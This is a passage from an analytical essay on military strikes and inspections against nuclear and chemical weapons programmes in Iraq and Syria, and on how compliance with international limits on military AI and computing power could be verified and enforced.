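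The argument that the strike usefully delayed a nuclear programme is stronger for al-Kibar than for Osirak. No inspectors or technicians from a cautious foreign supplier were watching the site, and Syria doesn't seem to have started again. Syria also had far less money than Iraq, and from 2011 it was in a civil war. Defenders of the raid often mention that Islamic State later captured the area around the site, but in 2007 Israel's planners could not have foreseen that or the civil war.

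### What other attacks on nuclear programmes show

The Syrian raid prompted Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps to write *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including attacks that were considered but not carried out let them test what makes leaders want to strike. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to hold states back. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), also by Fuhrmann and Kreps, adds that a history of violent conflict between the two states is usually necessary, and that authoritarian states are more likely to be targeted.

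Individual cases fit the finding about deterrence less well. Fuhrmann reports that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared international condemnation, and that the expected military consequences helped dissuade the United States from attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Such fears can prevent particular attacks without showing up as a general pattern, especially with so few cases.

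Kreps and Fuhrmann's second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and considers whether each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, for example, and a large bombing raid the next year set back its production by only a few months. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft left some Iraqi nuclear plants untouched because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

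Kreps and Fuhrmann also looked at indirect effects. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak may have set Iraq's nuclear program back more than the bombing did, since a country that depends on foreign suppliers can't easily replace what they built. But here too, it is uncertain what would have happened without the raid. Reiter points out that François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become France's president a month earlier, so France might have become less helpful anyway.

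Their finding about peacetime attacks rests on only two cases by their 2012 count, Iraq and Syria. The dispute over the Iraq strike shows how much depends on what the analyst thinks would have happened without it. Comparing Iraq and Syria, which never got the bomb, with China, Pakistan and North Korea, which escaped attack and did get it, doesn't solve the problem, because attackers prefer easy targets. A programme with one vital building and foreign suppliers is easier to bomb and also more likely to fail by itself.

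Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state with only a basic programme may decide that rebuilding is not worth it. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. For states between these stages, either outcome is possible. This fits Kreps and Fuhrmann's observation that the attacks that caused delay came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when an attack is also hardest to justify under international law.

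### What inspectors found in Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). It also assured Iraq that the ban on its exports, including oil, would end once it had disarmed.

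Inspectors quickly found that Iraq had declared only part of what it had. Iraq initially declared 48 working missiles and kept back another 85, nearly two-thirds of the total, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). The inspectors' thoroughness in the summer of 1991 surprised Saddam and led to a fuller declaration in March 1992, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq then admitted that it had kept many banned weapons but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer.

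The secret destruction caused trouble for the next twelve years because Iraq had got rid of the evidence along with the weapons, and so could not easily prove that the rest of its account was true. Even so, a British minister told Parliament in December 1997, in a written answer in *Hansard*, that UNSCOM's inspectors could account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq was known to have acquired. Iraq had bought those missiles abroad, which gave the inspectors a reliable starting total. They had no such total for the biological weapons, which Iraq made itself and denied having for four years. The Arms Control Association reports that UNSCOM found Iraq's eventual declaration too poor to serve even as a baseline.

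Inspectors in Iraq destroyed about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, over 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them and more than 38,000 munitions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, gives a slightly higher total for chemical agents and adds 16 buildings used for nuclear weapons work and the whole Al-Hakam biological weapons plant. Most of this work was finished by 1996. Bombers had attacked many of the same programmes for six weeks in 1991 but destroyed far less, mainly because the pilots did not know where to look, while inspectors could search buildings and read files.

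### Obstruction, threats and the bombing of 1998

Inspectors had this access because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. Even so, Iraq repeatedly blocked them until other states threatened or used force:

| When | What Iraq did | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 1991 | Fired warning shots near one team and held another in a car park for four days | Security Council demands and American warnings | Inspectors left with documents on the nuclear programme |
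| January 1993 | Refused to let UNSCOM use its own aircraft | American, British and French strikes | Flights resumed |
| Autumn 1997 | Expelled American inspectors | American build-up and Russian mediation | They returned within weeks |
| February 1998 | Closed presidential sites | American and British build-up, and a visit by the UN Secretary-General | Inspectors got in, with diplomats as escorts |
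| August to November 1998 | Stopped cooperating | American bombers took off | Iraq promised to cooperate, and the bombers turned back |
| December 1998 | Still did not cooperate fully, according to UNSCOM | Four days of American and British bombing | No inspections for nearly four years |

In the first five rows, coercion seems to have worked, but each concession lasted only until the next dispute, and the United States had to pay for another deployment every time. The demand was narrow, usually to give inspectors access to a particular site or allow a flight, and Iraq could meet it in a day. The January 1993 strikes included a cruise-missile attack on an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. Fuhrmann describes the attack as punishment for Iraq's failure to comply fully with inspections.

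The prospect of sanctions relief in return for disarmament was weakening over the same period. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support removing Saddam from power. Iraqi officials could reasonably conclude that full disarmament would bring little reward. Iraq also complained that UNSCOM was spying for its enemies. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

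UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, just before the bombing began. The United States and Britain said they wanted to degrade Iraq's weapons programmes, but Fuhrmann finds only one target relevant to nuclear weapons, a plant with machine tools that could help make centrifuges. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back. It had reopened sites several times under threat of bombing, but once the bombing was over, Saddam had less to lose by keeping them shut. The allies could have threatened a longer campaign, but they lacked Security Council agreement for one.

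UNSCOM's last major report, from January 1999, left many questions open. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the 2003 war, notes that UNSCOM could not verify the destruction of seven Iraqi-built missiles or of some warheads filled with chemical and biological agents. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC at the end of 1999. UNMOVIC and IAEA inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections, 1991-1998*.

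### The weapons Iraq no longer had

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It found some empty chemical shells and oversaw the destruction of about 65 al-Samoud missiles, which flew further than the UN allowed. It did not find the stockpiles that the American and British governments said Iraq was hiding. The invasion in March 2003 cut its work short.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that there were no such stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, as it had claimed, and had not restarted its nuclear programme after that year. Troops later found about 5,000 chemical munitions, but these dated from before the Gulf War and many were corroded. The survey group also found that Saddam had hoped to revive some weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

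So inspection and sanctions had disarmed Iraq much more thoroughly than the inspectors could prove. Saddam was partly to blame, because he had lied for years about weapons he did have and, the Survey Group thought, had kept some doubt alive to deter Iran. By 2002 he had almost no way to show that he had disarmed, since he would have denied having weapons whether or not he had them, and he had no records that could settle the matter. The American government took the gaps in his account as evidence of hidden weapons, but many were due to incomplete records.

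This also makes the December 1998 bombing harder to judge. If Iraq had few banned weapons left, the strikes had little to destroy. They also led to the loss of four years of information that might have made the case for war in 2003 harder to believe.

### How Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A year earlier President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". After the attack he announced that he was ready to strike Syria, but he first asked Congress for approval, which it looked likely to refuse. Britain's Parliament had already voted against taking part.

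Obama had threatened to attack Syria as punishment for using chemical weapons, and the threat became a demand that Syria give them up almost by accident. On 9 September a reporter asked the American secretary of state, John Kerry, what President Bashar al-Assad could do to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to do it. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea within hours, and Syria accepted it. Five days later the United States and Russia agreed a timetable for disarmament in Geneva, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

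Credibility alone can't explain why this worked, since Obama's support at home was so weak. Assad was being asked for something he could spare. The weapons mattered less to his survival than Russian help and his air force did, and giving them up removed the immediate danger of an American attack. Russia wanted to prevent that attack too, and could press Assad in private. The Geneva timetable also told him exactly what to do and by when:

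| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all stocks and sites | 21 September 2013 | Syria submitted its first declaration on time |
| Inspect every declared site | 27 October | Inspectors reached 21 of 23; fighting made the others too dangerous |
| Disable production and filling equipment | 1 November | Done a day early |
| Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December | The first shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
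| Ship out nearly all the rest | 5 February 2014 | The last shipment left on 23 June |
| Destroy everything | 30 June | Work on the declared chemicals ended in January 2016 |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, ran the operation with the UN. Its inspectors checked each site against Syria's declaration and watched Syrian workers wreck the machinery for mixing chemicals and filling shells. At one site the inspectors could not reach, Syrian staff used a sealed camera that recorded its position. Disabling the equipment first meant that Syria could not easily replace the chemical weapons it was about to give up.

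Syria then moved the chemicals through a war zone to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. Syria missed the February deadline by more than four months but was not attacked. It blamed the fighting for its delays, while Western governments suspected it of stalling. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, roughly twice the weight of agent that UNSCOM had destroyed in Iraq, although much of the Syrian total was ingredients it had not yet mixed into weapons.

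No realistic bombing campaign could have removed Syria's chemical weapons. Bombing a storage site risks spreading the toxic chemicals, and the short strike the United States planned in August 2013 would have left most of the stockpile in place. But relying on Syria's cooperation meant that Western governments that wanted Assad gone now needed him in office to declare, guard and transport his own weapons.

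### What Syria left out, and the strikes of 2017 and 2018

The inspectors' count in 2013 relied on Syria's own declaration of its chemical weapons. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check that declaration. The team found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria said it had never handled any, and Syria kept amending the declaration to add laboratories, chemicals and sites. By 2024 the team had settled only seven of the 26 problems it had raised.

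The agreement also did little to restrict chlorine. Syria could lawfully own it because water plants and factories need it, though the treaty bans its use as a weapon. OPCW investigators found that attackers were using it against Syrian villages from the spring of 2014, while the declared chemicals were still being removed from the country.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack from the air killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, in north-western Syria. A joint UN and OPCW investigation later held the Syrian government responsible. On 7 April the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base it said the aircraft had come from. It had warned Russia shortly beforehand so that Russian personnel could keep clear. Washington signalled through the warning and the choice of a single base that it was punishing one act and not starting a war against Assad. Syrian aircraft were flying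 from Shayrat again within about a day.

A year later, after a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. President Trump said he was prepared to continue until Syria stopped using chemical agents. The same night, his defence secretary, James Mattis, called the strikes a "one-time shot". Syria could take Trump's words as a continuing threat or Mattis's as a sign that the strikes were over.

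One of the three targets was a research centre at Barzah, in Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it in November 2017 and seen no violations of the treaty, although a later sample contained a controlled chemical that Syria had not properly explained. Either the allies knew something the inspectors had missed, or they were wrong about what the centre was still used for, and destroying it made it harder to find out which.

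The 2017 strike was not enough to deter Assad, since the chlorine attack on Douma came a year later. Large chemical attacks became rarer after the second round of strikes in April 2018, which is some evidence that those strikes deterred him. But he also had less use for chemical weapons. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within a day of the attack, and his forces were winning elsewhere with ordinary bombs.

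The strikes did not resolve the gaps in Syria's declaration, and the allies had not made resolving those gaps a condition for ending the strikes. Inspectors had to wait until Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successors offered to cooperate. The OPCW then said it had information on more than 100 sites that might have been used for chemical weapons work, besides the 26 that Assad's government had eventually declared.

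## What inspectors could check in a military AI programme

Outsiders have to look for the buildings, chips, electricity and people needed to train an AI model, because training leaves no residue like the nerve agent traces that inspectors found in Syria. How much outsiders can learn from these signs depends on what they want to know.

A government considering coercion needs to know whether a rival has a military AI programme and what the programme can do. After making a demand, it also needs to know whether the rival complied, and after an attack, whether the rival has rebuilt. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. The table compares the main methods of checking, drawing mostly on a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

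| Method | What it can show | How a state can evade it | Does it work without the state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and factories, and building work at them | Build underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking building | Yes |
| Power use | That a site draws as much electricity as a large data centre; sometimes whether it is training a model or running one | Spread the chips over many sites; claim another heavy use | Partly; outsiders can see substations, but detailed readings need meters |
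| Chip records | How many advanced chips a state has and where they should be | Smuggle chips, make them at home, or hide those bought before the records began | Partly, if foreign companies make the chips |
| On-site inspection | What a building contains, and whether it matches the declared design | Keep the site secret, or move files and equipment before the visit | No |
| Hardware monitoring | How much work the chips did, and whether it matches what the owner declared | Tamper with the devices, or use chips that have none | No |
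| Whistleblowers | The purpose of the work, hidden sites and false declarations | Use a small, loyal and closely watched staff | Partly; formal programmes need the state's cooperation |
| Intelligence | Potentially anything, including plans | Counter-intelligence and deception | Yes |

A data centre with many thousands of chips is hard to miss, and it often has its own electrical substation or a power plant next door. Disguised sites are harder to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect data centres on the seabed. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater, which could create new witnesses. Even when outsiders find a data centre, they need information from documents, staff or spies to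 learn whether it is used for military work.

Images and power readings indicate the scale of training but give only a rough idea of what a programme can do, because a better algorithm can produce a better model on the same chips. Inspectors can test a model directly if its owner gives them the right one. Testing the version that a company sells to the public would miss any more capable version that it keeps for the armed forces.

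How hard it is to check compliance depends on the demand. If a state has promised to own no more than a certain number of chips, inspectors only have to find its chips. If it has promised never to train a certain kind of model, they also have to account for everything the chips do, which takes hardware monitoring or very good sources inside the programme.

To detect rebuilding, inspectors need a record of what the state had before the attack, which they lacked for Iran's centrifuges. The attack might also destroy the monitoring devices and scatter the staff who could have reported a violation. Satellites would show new construction at the old site, but a state that expects another strike has good reason to build elsewhere. If the state has to import chips, its orders may be the best sign that it is rebuilding, but copying a saved model onto chips that survived may leave no sign.

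A list of computing centres would also help an attacker choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A weaker state that has already been bombed would take a greater risk by handing over such a list, because it could not retaliate massively as those two countries could.

### Why inspection exposes other secrets

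Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why states may refuse inspections even when they would gain from a mutual limit. They argue that whether a state refuses depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian technology and how closely the technology is connected to the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

Warships look different from cargo ships, so outsiders can count them without going aboard. Nuclear inspectors need much closer access, but nuclear work takes place in a few dedicated plants. A visit to a power station also reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

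The same AI algorithm can plan a supermarket's deliveries or a brigade's ammunition supply, and both jobs may run in one data centre. To rule out the military job, an inspector might have to examine the code, the training data and the way the owner uses the model, which would expose trade secrets and perhaps military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and think that an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would fail there.

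They expect AI to push other technologies into the dead zone too. Armed forces turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, and AI could speed up such conversions. A weapon without a crew also needs no cabin or life support, features that used to help outsiders recognise weapons. A cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship.

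Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that inspections can protect secrets. An inspector's test could run on a sealed computer that both sides have checked and that reports only whether the model passed. This could protect code and data, but it wouldn't help inspectors decide what counts as military. A sealed test can confirm that a training set contains no pictures of tanks, if both sides have agreed on that rule, but not whether a general-purpose model will later be used to plan deliveries or air strikes.

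Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make military AI easier to recognise. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Outsiders could then tell the missiles from the space rockets, although neither government made the change for that purpose.

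A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", could require military AI systems to carry technical markers or run on separate hardware and networks. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices or to avoid losing access to markets.

Markers on military models would work best with states that meant to follow the rules. A state that wanted to hide a military model could leave the marker off, and inspectors would have to search civilian computers to find it. Separate hardware for military models is more useful, because inspectors could check it without entering commercial data centres. It would also give an attacker a clearer target, which might discourage governments from using it but would protect civilians in a war.

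### Records of human control over weapons

For autonomous weapons, inspectors need to know whether a person approved each attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep records as evidence of human control.

When an operator approves an attack, the control system could store the image on the operator's screen, the command and the time. It would then compute a digital fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters any detail, and send it to an international body. The body couldn't reconstruct the image from the fingerprint, so the state would keep its secrets. If another government later claimed that a particular strike was autonomous, the body would ask for that record, compute its fingerprint again and compare it with the original.

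This avoids part of the dead-zone problem, because the state has to reveal only the records the body requests. The body could also use the records to detect human control that is only nominal. For example, an operator who approved 200 targets in an hour would have had an average of 18 seconds for each.

But a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the record since the system sent the fingerprint. Software could have created a false approval before then, or the state could have kept no record of the attack. To discover that a record is missing, inspectors would need other evidence that the attack took place, such as wreckage or a witness's video. They would also need the state's cooperation, which would be hardest to get during a war.

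Even accurate records cover only past attacks, and a software update can later let drones attack without waiting for approval. A state that expected its enemy to jam the link between drones and their operators would have a strong motive to install such an update just before a war, since a drone that must wait for a command it can't receive is of little use.

Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, could make such an update harder. Baker and colleagues discuss it for chips in data centres. On a drone, somebody would have to approve every update, and few armed forces would let a rival delay an urgent fix to their weapons. If the state approved its own updates, secure boot would give outsiders little assurance. Inspectors could instead check the software on a random sample of drones, but the owner could change it the next day. So a state that demands human control over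 a rival's weapons could at best confirm after an attack that a human had been in control, and could have little confidence that the same would be true of the next attack.

### Six layers of verification for large-scale AI

Inspectors have more evidence to examine when a project needs thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work on that scale and divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

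A state that wants to cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful violator would build a hidden data centre and have a 70 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

To reduce that chance, states could combine six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

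| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips produce signed records of their own work | Unsolved security problems; states may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work, and inspectors rerun samples of that work on trusted computers | Unsolved technical problems; someone has to make and install the sensors |
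| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but liars may escape notice |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance at short notice. States could probably get round the three that rely on hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues give no dates or probabilities for when each layer will be ready.

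One obstacle is the number of chips already in use. By one estimate, the American company Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Inspectors may also distrust the country that designed or made the chips, and engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture.

Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems but are less precise. If power readings were accurate to within 5 per cent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, enough for a project of the size that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to catch.

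The people-based layers of verification, which are whistleblowing, interviews and spying, work because large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each layer had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a small and loyal staff could defeat all three. Such teams will become more practical as AI takes over more programming.

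In an early practical trial, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used security features in chips to run confidential safety tests. All three wanted the trial to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how the features would perform against a government trying to cheat. More recent work also covers limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms and ranks them by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks.

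The six verification layers would miss much battlefield AI. Baker and colleagues concede that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes, and a state could train a drone's target-recognition software on far fewer chips than their study covers.

One option that Baker and colleagues describe would also let inspectors enforce the rules. AI chips could be designed to run at full speed only if their permission was regularly renewed, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But whoever gave the permission could threaten to shut down a rival's lawful computing in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

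### A draft agreement with enforcement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) combines verification with enforcement. The draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council.

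The main limits are on computing power. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and measure chips against the H100, an Nvidia model:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site | Prohibited |

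The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as many operations as it allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on unmonitored chips would affect many universities and small companies.

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the owner of a lawful, unmonitored set of 16 chips could secretly pass the lower training limit in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper one. To pass the upper limit in 18 days, a violator would need at least a hundred such sets working together.

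The coalition would find existing chips through intelligence agencies, police, sales records and inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. They would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would make the computing limits obsolete. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, training at the lower limit would achieve what training at the upper limit achieves today. They think inspectors could monitor the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

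The coalition would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions against a violator or a state outside the agreement. If these failed, members could disrupt the work by other means. The main text doesn't mention bombing, but it doesn't rule it out.

Under the draft, members would accept inspections in advance, which avoids the circular reasoning that MIRI's essay found in MAIM's plan to win inspections through threats. States outside the agreement would not have accepted inspections, so the coalition would have to rely largely on intelligence about them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a related difficulty with relying on threats of sabotage, which would require security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies and saboteurs.

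Verification would give little warning if a member openly left the agreement, because the member would still have its chips. At the speed assumed above, a state that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the upper limit in about a month. Other governments would know at once but would have very little time to try sanctions. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and say that destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories might extend the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

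*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that such an agreement might need little enforcement. If political leaders understood that a race to superintelligence would endanger all of them, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them from starting the race. This is plausible for governments that accept the danger. The hardest cases would be governments that think the danger is exaggerated or believe they can control the technology.

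The agreement would leave much military AI unrestricted. It exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and a drone's targeting software would probably need too little computing power to exceed the limits. Its enforcement provisions are therefore more relevant to MAIM than to a dispute over autonomous weapons.

### How sure a state should be before it uses force

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If ten of 1,000 data centres were breaking a rule, a test that caught 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would flag nine violators and about 50 compliant sites. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

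| Evidence against a site | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| Alarms from two independent tests | 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |
| Alarms from three independent tests | 7 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |

A test that caught every violator would raise the 15 per cent only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent. Requiring more alarms also strengthens the evidence, but inspectors would then miss about three of the ten violators instead of one. Requiring more alarms works only if the tests make different mistakes. Two tests based on power use might both mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a training centre, and the second alarm would then add almost no evidence.

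How certain a state should be before attacking depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a wrongful strike did four times as much harm as a justified one prevented, attacking would make sense only when the chance of a violation was above 80 per cent. Passing that threshold would take three alarms, since two would fall just short.

Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction would set a much lower standard for a strike. If a justified strike prevented 19 times as much harm as a wrongful one caused, a 5 per cent chance that the site was in violation would be enough. A single alarm would then justify a strike, even if striking after every alarm meant bombing about 50 innocent sites to hit nine violators. Members of an agreement could therefore see the same evidence but disagree about whether to attack, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A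 wrongful strike on a nuclear power could also be catastrophic, which makes the low standard hard to defend in the case that worries MIRI most.

Governments have options between doing nothing and bombing. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive inspections. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its computing centres while they investigate. Governments could also impose partial penalties.

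A temporary shutdown requires much less certainty than a strike because the owner can turn the machines back on. If shutting down an innocent site caused a tenth of the harm that stopping a violation would prevent, a 9 per cent chance of a violation would justify a shutdown, so one alarm would be enough.

The state could refuse to shut down, but an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. That would give other members clear grounds for penalties, even though refusal would not prove that the state was hiding anything, just as Iran's refusals of inspection did not.

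It also matters who judges the evidence. The IAEA checks compliance but leaves enforcement to governments, usually by reporting a violation to the UN Security Council. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both gather evidence about each other and lead the agreement's governing body. A separate inspectorate might be easier to trust, but it would lack the major powers' intelligence agencies. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so even an independent body would probably depend on rival governments for some of its best evidence.
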